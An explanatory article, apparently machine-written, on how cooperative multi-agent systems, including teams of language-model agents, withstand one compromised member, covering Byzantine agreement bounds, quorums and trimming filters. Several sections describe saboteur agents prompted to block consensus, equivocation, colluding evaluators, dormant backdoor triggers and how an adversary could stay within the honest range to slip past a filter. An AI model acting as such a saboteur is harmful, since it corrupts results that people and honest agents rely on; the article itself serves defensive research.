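# Resilience of cooperative multi-agent systems to one compromised member

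## What does it mean for one team member to be compromised, and how is the damage measured?

A cooperative multi-agent system is a group of computers, robots or AI programs that pursue a shared goal by exchanging information and combining their contributions. Such groups keep copies of a database consistent, train machine-learning models on data stored in many places, control traffic lights and power grids and, since about 2023, answer questions as teams of language models. Because every member relies on what the others send, one member that breaks down, falls under an outsider's control or pursues a different goal can spoil the result for all of them. The system's resilience is its ability to keep doing its job when that happens.

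Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, built a team of this sort from seven language-model agents, which all receive the same mathematics problem. Each answers alone, sends its answer to the agents it is connected to, reads theirs and revises its own, for six rounds. Four of the agents run on a strong model and two on a weaker one. The seventh replays answers from a weak model and gives each a confidence score of 1.0, the highest possible.

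The seventh agent is a compromised member, meaning that its behaviour departs from what the team relies on. The cause may be a fault, capture by an outsider or a misaligned goal. The other six are honest members, meaning that they follow the agreed procedure, whether or not their answers are right. They include the two weak agents, which may get many problems wrong.

The literature often uses n for the number of team members (here seven) and f for the largest number of compromised members that a method can withstand. The value of f describes the method, not the team. Lee and colleagues set f to three, although their team has only one saboteur, because they also want protection against mistakes by the two weak agents.

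### From breakdown to sabotage

The mildest thing a compromised member can do is crash, which *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (Clement, Junqueira and colleagues, 2012) defines as a fault after which a process takes no further steps. A crashed member adds no false information, but the others may wait for it in vain.

A member that errs at random causes more trouble, since its errors look like ordinary contributions. Language models are prone to such errors because, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out, their outputs are randomly sampled, so the same agent may respond differently under identical conditions. Asking again tends to average these errors out, but it doesn't help with persistent errors, which language models also make. The same paper describes their abilities as "spiky", meaning that a model can excel at physics without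 being competent at mathematics. An agent with such a gap can give the same wrong answer every time, and its teammates will share the gap if they run on the same model.

A member that works against the team can choose its errors. It can answer correctly for a long time, then lie on the one question where the other members disagree.

Theorists mostly treat all of this as a single case, the Byzantine member, which can behave in any way, including lying and telling different members different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city and agreeing by messenger on whether to attack. Loyal generals follow the algorithm, while traitors "may do anything they wish".

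The main reason for merging the cases is that an agent that reads a wrong answer cannot tell whether a slip, a lack of ability or an attacker produced it. Lee and colleagues build that ignorance into their model. Clement and colleagues note that the causes of arbitrary faults range from software bugs to malicious attacks. A guarantee that holds whatever the bad member does requires no diagnosis and no list of known attacks. Chen, Su and Xu (2017) go further in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, giving the faulty machines complete knowledge of the system and letting a different set of machines be faulty in each round.

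This generality makes the analysis less realistic. A proof that no method survives f traitors establishes that a sufficiently clever adversary may exist, not that a team with f bad members will fail. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) draws this distinction explicitly. A designer who treats the bound as a forecast will add protection that the actual threat does not call for.

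The Byzantine model's assumptions about the compromised member are very pessimistic, but a less obvious drawback is that its assumptions about the rest of the team are rather optimistic. Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general executes the algorithm correctly, which is reasonable for a processor running a few lines of code but much less so for a language model. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) calls it unclear how guarantees for deterministic algorithms translate to agents that respond to prompts and act partly at random. The theory also needs a value for f, the number of bad members, but Anand and Pappas observe that a defender rarely knows this number and has at best an upper limit.

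### A team as a graph

How much harm one member can do depends partly on whom it can reach. A graph shows this, with each member as a node and each communication channel as a link between two nodes. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) uses arrows for the links because influence may run in only one direction. An arrow from j to i means that member i receives information from member j, and i's neighbours are all the members it receives information from.

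If all seven agents talk to one another, the graph is complete and has 21 two-way links. If six of them communicate only through the seventh, it has six links, and the seventh is a hub. Where the contributions are numbers, each arrow can also carry a weight. In the standard averaging scheme, member i replaces its value at every step with

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij · x_j(t),

where w_ij is the weight that i gives to j's value, the sum runs over i's neighbours and i itself, and the weights add up to one.

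LeBlanc and colleagues also use the graph to distinguish a global limit (at most f compromised members in the whole network) from a local limit (at most f among the neighbours of any honest member). With a local limit of one, a large, sparse network may contain dozens of compromised members, provided that no honest member listens to more than one of them.

### What makes one bad member more dangerous than another

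The damage a compromised member can do depends first on its position in the network. A compromised hub can alter or withhold everything the others exchange, while a compromised member at the edge has to get its false messages past the hub. The member's role also matters. In some protocols, one agent acts as leader and proposes an answer for the others to vote on. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that a run of bad leaders delays the decision and that the group may accept a leader's answer even when a better one was available.

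The adversary's knowledge of the defence can matter as much. LeBlanc and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the network and the intentions of the other members. Experiments often use a weaker adversary. Anand and Pappas instructed their hostile agents to propose values near the top or bottom of the permitted range, but did not tell them that the honest agents would discard extreme values. They acknowledge that an adversary could have evaded this rule by keeping its proposals within the honest agents' range. A defence's success against an uninformed attacker is therefore weak evidence that it would work against an informed one.

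A compromised member can also equivocate, which means sending different messages to different members in the same round. Clement and colleagues credit the term to Chun and colleagues. Suppose the compromised agent in the team of seven reports the answer 12 to three of its teammates and 15 to the other three. The two groups now have different information about the team's answers, and neither can detect this until they compare the messages they received. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, attribute to equivocation the classical requirement that a team have more than 3f members, where f is the number of compromised members. A team with one compromised member therefore needs at least four members in total.

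Whether a compromised member can equivocate, meaning tell different members different things, depends on the medium. It can do so over separate private channels, but not when members broadcast or observe one another through sensors, because everyone then receives the same signal. LeBlanc and colleagues reserve the word "malicious" for a member that misbehaves but sends everyone the same value. Berdoz and colleagues call their hostile agents Byzantine but do not allow them to equivocate, forge identities or suppress messages. "Byzantine" agents in two different studies may therefore have quite different powers.

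A compromised member may also wait before attacking. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, sorts attacks by how long they take to show. Some act within a single model call or session, while others act across sessions through corrupted memory or stay dormant in the model's weights until a trigger appears. Waiting is most effective against a team that judges its members by their record, because the record stays clean until the attack.

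Finally, the compromised member may make the others malicious too. Chu considers this a real possibility among language-model agents, where malicious intent could spread from agent to agent through the trust between them. In the generals' story, by contrast, a traitor can mislead a loyal general but cannot turn him into a traitor.

### What counts as a contribution

Four research fields have worked on the problem, and a "contribution" is something different in each.

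In distributed computing, several processors must agree on a value, such as a command or a sensor reading. Each processor sends the others a value, called its contribution. Often any value in a reasonable range is acceptable, as long as all honest processors settle on the same one.

In federated and distributed learning, many machines train one shared model while each keeps its own data. Chen and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, with a central server and a set of worker machines. Each worker's contribution is a gradient, a list of numbers that indicates how to adjust each of the model's parameters to fit that worker's data better. The server merges these contributions into one result with a formula called an aggregation rule. *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) studies the version without a server, in which devices exchange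 updates directly with their neighbours.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents learn by trial and error to maximise a shared reward. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses the common formal model, in which each agent sees only part of the situation and picks an action. That action is the agent's contribution, and the reward depends on the actions' joint effect on the environment, not on a formula that combines them.

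Language-model teams exchange text. In Berdoz and colleagues' game, agents propose a number and write a justification that all the other agents can read. Because a justification can persuade, a fixed weight can't represent how much it will influence an agent that reads it.

### Measuring the damage

The simplest measure of damage is the loss in task performance, but the result depends on whose performance is counted. Lee and colleagues record the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after they communicate, the separate accuracies of the strong and weak honest agents, the majority vote of the whole team and the majority vote of the honest agents alone. If all six honest agents are right and the compromised one is wrong, average accuracy is 86 per cent, although the team's majority vote is correct and shows no loss. If the compromised agent persuades three honest agents to adopt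 its wrong answer, average accuracy falls to 43 per cent and the vote is wrong too. The measured loss also depends on the baseline, because a comparison with seven honest members includes the help the compromised member failed to give, while a comparison with six isolates the harm it did.

When agents work for a reward, the natural measure is their expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Li and colleagues define robustness as the expected reward while a disturbance lasts. Resilience, in their narrower use of the word, is the expected reward after the disturbance ends, starting from the state it left behind. A team may perform well under steady interference but be unable to recover from an unfamiliar state, or the reverse. The type of disturbance also needs to be stated. Li and colleagues replace part of one agent's behaviour with random actions, with the most harmful action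 at each step, or with a policy that has learned to do damage over the whole episode.

Computer scientists also distinguish between safety failures and liveness failures. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, which remains possible however long a run has lasted. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of a program's runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. A team has a safety failure if it settles on a wrong or inconsistent result, and a liveness failure if it never settles.

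Experimenters cannot observe a team indefinitely, so they set a deadline. Berdoz and colleagues stop after 50 rounds and sort the outcomes into valid consensus, invalid consensus and no consensus. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for single agents and teams on long tasks, separating runs that end in a wrong output from runs that stall, break off or exhaust their budget.

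The definition of a wrong result is less settled than these categories suggest. Berdoz and colleagues accept an agreed value only if some honest agent held it at the start. LeBlanc and colleagues accept anything within the range of the honest starting values. Anand and Pappas require only that the honest agents finish with the same number, so they would not count it as damage if a compromised member moved the whole team to a number of its own choosing. Lamport and colleagues admitted that a "bad plan" is hard to define, and argued that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That argument works for a choice between attack and retreat on balanced evidence, but not for a mathematics problem. If three honest agents have the right answer and three have the wrong one, a compromised seventh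 can make the team choose the wrong one.

When members contribute numbers, statisticians measure an aggregation rule's resilience by its breakdown point, the smallest share of compromised members that can push the result arbitrarily far from the honest one. Suppose six honest members report 10, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 14. If a seventh reports 12, the mean is 12; if it reports 712, the mean is 112, and a larger lie would move it further. A single compromised member can break the mean in this way however large the team is. The median stays at 12 whatever the seventh member reports, and breaks only when four of the seven are compromised. Some texts, including *Robust estimators*, instead give the largest share a rule can withstand, which is one member fewer, so zero for the mean and three sevenths for this median.

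A breakdown point is the share of compromised members at which damage becomes unlimited, but it doesn't measure the damage a smaller share can do. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) therefore pairs it with a constant c. While the compromised share δ stays below the breakdown point, the expected squared error must remain under c·δ·ρ², where ρ reflects how far apart the honest contributions lie. A compromised member can therefore do more damage when the honest members differ more. Rankings and votes need a different measure because their error is always finite. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) uses the smallest fraction of corrupted votes that shifts the outcome by a chosen distance, which is similar to the margin of victory in an election.

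Another measure of damage is the compromised member's share in the final result. In a single unweighted average of seven values, that share is one seventh. It grows if the others give that member more weight, or if they average repeatedly while its value stays fixed, because it then pulls their values toward its own in every round. Text has no such numerical share, so the nearest equivalent is to run the same task with an honest member in its place and count how often the result changes.

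Protection has drawbacks even when no member is compromised. It requires more computation. The procedure that Lee and colleagues propose takes n(1 + 2T) model calls for n agents over T rounds, which comes to 91 for seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven calls if each agent simply answers once. Protection can also lose information. Suppose the seventh member in the example above is honest and reports 26 because it alone has seen something that the others missed. The mean moves to 14, while the median stays at 12 regardless of the size of the discrepancy, just as it would if the report were a lie.

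## How many members does it take to reach agreement despite one liar?

A team that has to settle on one value needs at least four members to withstand one liar, and at least 3f + 1 to withstand f liars. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved this in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, which deals with computers that must agree on a clock time or a sensor reading. If nothing is faulty, the computers can exchange their values and take an average. But a faulty computer can send different values to different computers, which will then compute different averages. Before this result, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one, because the two good processors could outvote it.

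Pease and colleagues called their goal interactive consistency. Each member starts with a private value and finishes with a list containing one value for each member. All honest members must finish with the same list, and the entry for an honest member must be the value it really held. The entry for a compromised member can be any value, provided the honest members' lists match. The honest members don't have to identify the compromised member. Once their lists match, they can all apply the same formula, such as a median, and get the same result.

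In the Byzantine generals paper, Lamport and colleagues break this task into smaller ones by looking at a single sender. A commander sends an order to n − 1 lieutenants, and two conditions must hold:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

A team builds the full list by running the procedure n times, with each member as commander once. The messages are "oral", meaning a recipient knows who sent each message and notices if one fails to arrive, but has no proof of what a third member said.

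### Why three members are too few

Suppose commander A has two lieutenants, B and C, and one of the three is a traitor. A orders B to attack, but C tells B that A ordered a retreat. A may be loyal and have ordered both lieutenants to attack, in which case C is lying. Or A may be the traitor and have sent them different orders, in which case C is telling the truth. If A is loyal, B must attack. Since B can't tell which situation it is in, it must attack in both.

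C has the same problem in reverse. If A orders C to retreat and B reports an order to attack, A may be loyal and B lying, so C must retreat. But if A is the traitor, it can send "attack" to B and "retreat" to C. Both lieutenants then report honestly what they heard, yet B attacks and C retreats. A more cautious rule, such as retreating whenever the reports conflict, doesn't help, because a lying C could then make B disobey a loyal commander.

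Pease and colleagues proved that three members can't reach agreement if one is a liar, even with unlimited rounds of discussion. Lamport and colleagues refer readers to that proof and warn them to distrust informal arguments like the one above, because equally plausible ones have supported false results.

Three generals cannot withstand one traitor, and this result extends to larger teams. Suppose a procedure let six members withstand two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two members. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the generals could withstand one traitor, which contradicts the result. No such procedure therefore exists for six members, and the same reasoning rules one out for any team of 3f or fewer members with f traitors.

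Lamport and colleagues show that more than two-thirds of the generals must be loyal even if they only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, rather than agree exactly. If fewer were enough, a commander could use an attack time of one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat", and the generals would have solved the original problem of exact agreement, which is impossible with so few.

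### How four members manage it

With a fourth member, the lieutenants can take a majority. Lamport and colleagues' procedure for handling one traitor has two rounds. First the commander sends an order to each of three lieutenants. Then each lieutenant tells the other two which order he received. Every lieutenant has three reports, one from the commander and two from the other lieutenants, and follows the majority. He counts a missing message as "retreat", and he also retreats if no two reports agree.

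The table shows the messages in two cases. In the first, A orders an attack and lieutenant D lies about it. In the second, A is the traitor and sends "retreat" to C but "attack" to B and D.

| Traitor | Lieutenant | Heard from A | Heard from the other two | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B | attack | C: attack; D: retreat | attack |
| D | C | attack | B: attack; D: retreat | attack |
| A | B | attack | C: retreat; D: attack | attack |
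| A | C | retreat | B: attack; D: attack | attack |
| A | D | attack | B: attack; C: retreat | attack |

When D lies, B and C each have two true reports and one false one, and D can't change that by telling them different things. When A lies, all three lieutenants are honest, so they end up with the same three reports, though from different sources, and any fixed rule leads them to the same decision. C attacks although A told him to retreat, but this breaks no condition because lieutenants only have to obey a loyal commander. If A sends three different orders, no two reports agree and all three retreat.

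### Rounds, messages and links

With more traitors, a lieutenant can no longer accept a colleague's report without checking it. The lieutenants therefore treat each report as an order and check it by running the same procedure in a smaller group. This takes f + 1 rounds, and Lamport and colleagues credit Fischer and Lynch with proving that no procedure can always finish in fewer. The number of messages grows much faster than the number of rounds. The table gives the smallest team for each f and the number of messages it needs to distribute a single order if members send every report separately.

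| Traitors (f) | Members (3f + 1) | Rounds (f + 1) | Connectivity (2f + 1) | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 3,609 |

Connectivity is the smallest number of members whose removal would cut some of the remaining members off from the others. Anand and Pappas explain that a network needs a connectivity of at least 2f + 1 to tolerate f traitors. Two members without a direct link depend on others to pass on their messages. If they have 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediate member, the traitors can corrupt at most f of those routes, so the honest routes outnumber the corrupted ones.

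For a team to tolerate one traitor, each member needs links to at least three others. A team of seven can meet this requirement with 11 of its 21 possible links. But if its members communicate only through a hub, the connectivity is one, and the team can't withstand a compromised hub however many members it has. With oral messages, as Lamport and colleagues note, nobody can tell whether a link between two members has failed or one of those members has, so f has to cover failed links as well as failed members.

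### What signatures change

The traitors in these examples do their damage by misreporting what someone else said. Digital signatures prevent this. A signature is a piece of data that only the sender can produce and anyone can check, so a traitor can withhold a signed order but can't alter it unnoticed.

Three members are then enough to withstand one traitor. If A signs "attack" for B and "retreat" for C, the lieutenants show each other their orders. Both then have the same two conflicting orders signed by A, so they know A is the traitor, and they reach the same decision by applying the same fixed rule. If C is the traitor, he has no conflicting order signed by A to show B, so B obeys A.

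Lamport and colleagues prove that with signatures the procedure works for any number of members and any number f of traitors. It still takes f + 1 rounds in a fully connected team. Signatures also make the requirement on links much weaker, since honest members only need to be able to reach one another through other honest members.

Lamport's later note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* gives 2f + 1 members as sufficient with signatures, where f is the number of compromised members. Having that many matters when the members go on to vote. Signatures can ensure that everyone counts the same votes in a team of any size, but the honest members are certain to win only if they outnumber the compromised ones. Signatures also don't prevent a member from lying about its own value.

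### Unreliable timing

The procedures described so far require members to notice when a message is missing, so in practice they need deadlines and roughly synchronised clocks. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that, with no limit on how long a message or a member may take, no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision if even one member may crash. This holds even when nobody lies and every message eventually arrives. The other members can't distinguish a crashed member from a slow one, so they don't know whether to keep waiting. The proof starts from a situation in which both decisions are still possible and shows that a suitable delay can always lead to another such situation, so the decision can be postponed for ever. The result does not rule out agreement in practice, because designers can assume some limit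 on delays, or let members make random choices so that they reach a decision with probability one.

### Quorums in a working system

*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a procedure for networks such as the internet, where message delays have no reliable limit. The procedure keeps several copies of a service, called replicas, which must carry out clients' requests in the same order. One replica, the primary, assigns a number to each request, and the others check its work.

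The replicas authenticate their messages cryptographically, but they still need 3f + 1 members to tolerate f compromised ones, because authentication doesn't determine how long a replica should wait for replies. In a team of four with one compromised member, a replica can't wait for all four to reply, since the compromised one may never do so. It has to act on three replies, and one of those may come from the compromised member while the fourth member is honest but slow.

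Any three of the four replicas form a quorum. Two quorums always share at least two replicas (3 + 3 − 4 = 2), and at most one of those is compromised, so at least one shared replica is honest. The three honest replicas also form a quorum, so the compromised one can't block a decision by staying silent. With three replicas and quorums of two, two quorums might share only one replica, which could be the compromised one.

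Suppose the primary, A, is compromised. It tells B that request number 7 is "pay Smith" and tells C and D that it is "pay Jones". An honest replica supports only one request for each number, so "pay Smith" can get support from at most A and B, while "pay Jones" can get a quorum from A, C and D. Both requests could succeed only if an honest replica supported both. If A sends a different request to each of the others, no request gets a quorum. The replicas' timers then run out and the next replica takes over as primary.

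Another phase protects decisions when the primary changes. After a replica sees a quorum for a request, it tells the others, and it carries out the request only once three replicas, including itself, have reported a quorum. A new primary must consult a quorum before it starts work. That quorum shares an honest member with the earlier one, so the new primary learns of the request. The client accepts a result once f + 1 replicas (here two) have sent it, because at least one of them must be honest.

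Delays can't make this system give inconsistent answers, but they can stop it from answering. It is guaranteed to answer eventually only under the weak assumption that delays don't keep growing indefinitely. Castro and Liskov used the procedure to build a file service that was only 3 per cent slower in their tests than a standard service without replicas. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (Castro and Liskov, 2002) reports later tests with four and seven replicas, in which the service ran between 2 per cent faster and 24 per cent slower than standard versions.

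The guarantee holds only while at most f replicas are compromised, and choosing the right number of replicas doesn't ensure this. Castro and Liskov recommend giving replicas different software, administrators and passwords. They warn that replication brings little benefit if replicas tend to fail together, because more than f faults are then almost as likely as a single fault. Four agents that run on the same language model and read the same poisoned document tend to fail together in this way.

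### Agreement on a wrong value

All these results guarantee that the honest members agree, but not that the value they agree on is true or wise. Suppose three honest members have sensor readings of 10, 12 and 13, and a fourth, compromised member tells everyone 900. Every honest member records the same list, 10, 12, 13 and 900, as interactive consistency requires. If they then take the mean, they all get 233.75.

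Lamport and colleagues make the same point about a faulty radar in a missile-defence system. Their procedure ensures that all processors use the same reading, even if that reading is meaningless. They recommend using several radars as well as several processors, which reduces dependence on any one radar but doesn't settle how to combine the readings. The guarantees also don't cover honest mistakes, so if every honest member believes the same falsehood, a correct procedure will lead them all to agree on it.

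### Do language-model agents agree when asked to?

Language-model agents often talk until they seem to agree, without following any proven procedure. Berdoz and colleagues used their number-proposing game to test how well this works. Each honest agent starts with a random number between 0 and 50, and no agent has a reason to prefer one number to another. After every round of proposals and justifications, the agents vote on whether to stop, and the game ends when two-thirds vote yes. A run succeeds if all the honest agents finish with the same number and at least one of them started with it.

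Of 600 runs without a compromised agent, only 41.6 per cent succeeded. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6 per cent of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3 per cent. Qwen3-14B also did worse when its prompt warned that there might be compromised agents, succeeding in 59.1 per cent of runs, compared with 75.4 per cent when the prompt did not mention them.

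If every agent had announced its starting number and then adopted the lowest number announced, all of these runs would have succeeded within two rounds. The failures therefore reflect how these models negotiate rather than what a team of agents could achieve with a suitable procedure. They are also consistent with the 3f + 1 theorem, which guarantees that a working procedure exists, not that any group of well-meaning members will find it. Anand and Pappas reached the same conclusion with 15 honest agents running on another small model, Llama-3.2-3B. These agents often failed to agree even though the theorem's condition held, but succeeded almost every time once a filter removed extreme proposals.

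Berdoz and colleagues then combined eight honest Qwen3-14B agents with one, two, three or four Byzantine ones and ran each combination 25 times. They report that even one Byzantine agent made successful agreement collapse. Most of the failed runs hit the 50-round limit and few ended in agreement on an invalid number, so these were mainly liveness failures. A single Byzantine agent could not have caused them just by refusing to vote to stop, because stopping took only six of the nine votes and eight agents were honest. It must have kept the honest agents from settling on a number or from recognising that they had done so.

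Timeouts may have predominated largely because of the saboteurs' instructions. Their prompt told them to prevent agreement and counted a missed deadline as a win, so they had little reason to steer the group towards a particular number. An attacker who wanted a specific outcome might cause more safety failures. The experiment also understates the danger in one respect, because the saboteurs could not equivocate (tell different members different things), and equivocation is what makes the original problem so hard.

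It may overstate the danger in other respects. Berdoz and colleagues tested only one sabotage strategy and two small models from one family, and stronger models may negotiate much better. The samples are also small. With 25 runs, an observed success rate of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

### When honest copies give different answers

The main objection to using language-model agents as replicas in a proven procedure, such as Castro and Liskov's system, is that replication presumes honest copies give identical outputs. Lamport and colleagues state this as the assumption behind majority voting, and Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic, so the same operation in the same state always produces the same result. Because language models' outputs are partly random, two honest agents may answer the same question in different words or reach different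 conclusions. A client that waits for two identical replies may never receive them, and comparing texts can't distinguish an honest agent with unusual phrasing from a liar.

Castro and Liskov had already dealt with a small version of this problem. A file server records when a file was last changed, and four replicas reading their own clocks would record slightly different times. Castro and Liskov have the replicas agree on the time before carrying out the request. The primary can propose a time for the others to check, or it can collect proposals from 2f + 1 replicas and send the same set to all replicas, each of which takes the median. Random variation does no harm if it occurs before the members exchange their values and every later step is deterministic.

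The simplest way to apply this to language models is to have the agents agree on a canonical answer, such as a number, a multiple-choice letter or a fixed verdict, and ignore how they word it. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) built a protocol intended to certify the reasoning as well as the verdict, because two agents can give the same verdict for incompatible reasons. The protocol extracts a structured record from each agent's text, including its verdict, confidence and evidence, then certifies a value computed from these records if at least 2f + 1 agents sign it.

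When agents wrote free text, a filter based on similarity of meaning could not separate honest agents from attackers, because the honest agents' explanations differed more from one another than from the attackers'. A stricter output format reduced the variation among honest agents twentyfold but left the attackers' deviation unchanged, which made attackers easier to detect.

While checking their own protocol, Xu and colleagues also found that it could be made to certify the wrong verdict, even though it satisfied every theorem they had proved about it. Suppose eight honest agents assess a claim. Five find the evidence insufficient and three find that it supports the claim. Two compromised agents vote "support", which ties the vote at five each, and the protocol's published tie-break rule favours "support". Five signatures are enough for a quorum when f is two, so the protocol certifies the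 honest minority's verdict. Xu and colleagues closed this gap by requiring the winning verdict to lead by at least one vote, which reduced the share of rounds that ended in a decision by at most two percentage points.

In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park let the answers differ and have the team agree on scores instead. Several worker agents answer the question independently. A second group, the evaluators, grades each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria: factual errors, fabrication, failure to follow the instructions, inconsistency with the context and faulty logic. The evaluators exchange their grades through a reliable broadcast protocol, which ensures that all honest evaluators receive the same grades even if a sender tries to send different grades to different evaluators.

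Each evaluator then combines each answer's grades by computing their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to those grades. The answer with the highest combined score wins, and a fixed rule breaks ties. Since all honest evaluators apply the same calculation to the same grades, they choose the same answer. The design assumes signatures, a known limit on delays and an honest majority in each group, so it can work with fewer than 3f + 1 members.

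On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, this system chose the right answer 71 times. Jo and Park give figures of 64 and 50 for systems in which a leader proposes an answer and needs a two-thirds or a simple majority, respectively. They did not run those systems, but assumed that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list of workers' answers. With nine workers, this compares the top-ranked answer with the fourth and fifth, and the top answer should easily do better if the ranking is sensible.

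Jo and Park also tested the system against dishonest evaluators. For one question, they took eight honest evaluators and added colluding ones, who gave full marks to a compromised worker's answer and zero to all others. The system still chose a correct answer with six colluders but failed with seven, although honest evaluators were still the majority. An honest majority prevents the geometric median from moving arbitrarily far, but grades have a fixed range, and a limited shift was enough to change the winner. By the scores Jo and Park report for this question, a plain average would have withstood five colluders, only one fewer than the geometric median.

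The system also depends on how well the honest evaluators judge. In the same example, they ranked a wrong answer fourth, ahead of two correct ones. Without the three answers ranked above it, they would all have agreed on that wrong answer.

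## How can a network stop one member from dragging everyone's estimate?

Sensors on a power grid or robots in a field often exchange numbers only with their neighbours. They can still reach a common estimate through DeGroot averaging, in which each member repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. This needs no leader and no map of the network, but a single member can pull all the others to its own number by never changing it.

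### One member that never moves

Three members, A, B and C, all hear one another and give each of the three values a weight of one third. A starts at 10, B at 14 and C at 30. If everyone follows the rule, each computes (10 + 14 + 30)/3 = 18 in the first round, and they all stay there. C's starting value has a weight of one third in the result.

Now let C report 30 in every round, whatever it hears. A and B still move to 18 in the first round, but in the second they compute (18 + 18 + 30)/3 = 22, then 24.7, then 26.4. If m(t) is the average of A's and B's values after t rounds, the next average is (2m(t) + 30)/3, so

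30 − m(t+1) = ⅔ · (30 − m(t)).

The gap shrinks by a third in every round, from 18 at the start to about 0.3 after ten rounds. A and B both end up with C's value, whatever values they started with.

Giving C less weight only delays this. If A and B each give C a weight of 1 per cent, C needs about 460 rounds to move their estimates 99 per cent of the way to its own number. Cutting the link between A and C doesn't prevent it either, as long as A listens to B and B listens to C. C can also choose a number far outside the range of the honest members' starting values.

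### Discarding the extremes

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, solved the problem for teams in which everyone hears everyone. Their goal, approximate agreement, has two conditions. The honest members must stop with values that lie within some small chosen distance of one another, and each of these values must lie within the range of the honest starting values. In every round, each member takes four steps:

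1. It sends its current value to all members, including itself.
2. It collects n values, filling in a default number for any that are missing.
3. It discards the f highest and the f lowest.
4. It averages the rest. (If f is more than one, it averages only the lowest remaining value and every f-th value above it.)

A compromised member can send different numbers to different members, so two honest members may compute different averages. But if a team with f compromised members has at least 3f + 1 members in total, the same bound as for exact agreement, the gap between the highest and lowest honest values shrinks by at least half each round. In a team of seven with one compromised member, the gap falls to a fifth or less, because two honest members' lists differ only in the compromised member's entry and each member averages five values. Dolev and colleagues also proved that no rule of this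 kind can guarantee a larger reduction in a single round if it always keeps honest members within the range of honest values.

A variant works even when messages can take arbitrarily long, the setting of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's impossibility result. In a network of n members, up to f of them compromised, each member waits for only n − f values before it computes its average. This requires at least 5f + 1 members, or six to tolerate one compromised member.

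### The same filter with only neighbours

LeBlanc and colleagues adapted the trimming filter to networks in which members hear only their neighbours, and called their version W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). Each member discards the f highest of the values above its own and the f lowest of those below it. If there are fewer than f values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then takes a weighted average of its own value and the remaining ones. Unlike the older filter, W-MSR never makes a member discard its own value, the only one it knows to be honest.

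In this example, four honest members, A, B, C and D, form a ring in which each hears its two neighbors, so A hears B and D. A fifth member, E, is linked to all four. E is compromised and reports 100 in every round. The table shows two rounds with f = 1 and equal weights.

| Round | Member and value | Hears | Discards | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 9 | B: 12; D: 18; E: 100 | 100 | 13 |
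| 1 | B: 12 | A: 9; C: 14; E: 100 | 9 and 100 | 13 |
| 1 | C: 14 | B: 12; D: 18; E: 100 | 12 and 100 | 16 |
| 1 | D: 18 | A: 9; C: 14; E: 100 | 9 and 100 | 16 |
| 2 | A: 13 | B: 13; D: 16; E: 100 | 100 | 14 |
| 2 | B: 13 | A: 13; C: 16; E: 100 | 100 | 14 |
| 2 | C: 16 | B: 13; D: 16; E: 100 | 13 and 100 | 16 |
| 2 | D: 16 | A: 13; C: 16; E: 100 | 13 and 100 | 16 |

The gap between the highest and lowest honest values falls from 9 to 3 and then to 2. In later rounds, A and B rise towards 16.

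E's false value never enters an average, but it still affects the outcome. The honest members end at 16, well above the 13.25 mean of their starting values. Each member may discard only one value above its own, and that value is always E's, so it keeps high honest values while discarding low ones. If E had reported 0 in every round, the honest members would have ended at 10.5.

### Why honest values stay in range

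W-MSR keeps honest members within the range of their starting values, whatever the shape of the network. To see why, suppose an honest member keeps a value above M, the highest value any honest member currently holds. That value is also above the member's own, so the member must have discarded f others at least as high. All f + 1 values exceed M, so they must come from compromised neighbours. But an honest member has at most f compromised neighbours, so it cannot have kept a value above M. The same argument shows that it cannot keep a value below the lowest honest one. Every value that goes into the average is therefore within the current honest range, and so is the average. The range therefore never widens, and honest values stay within the original range.

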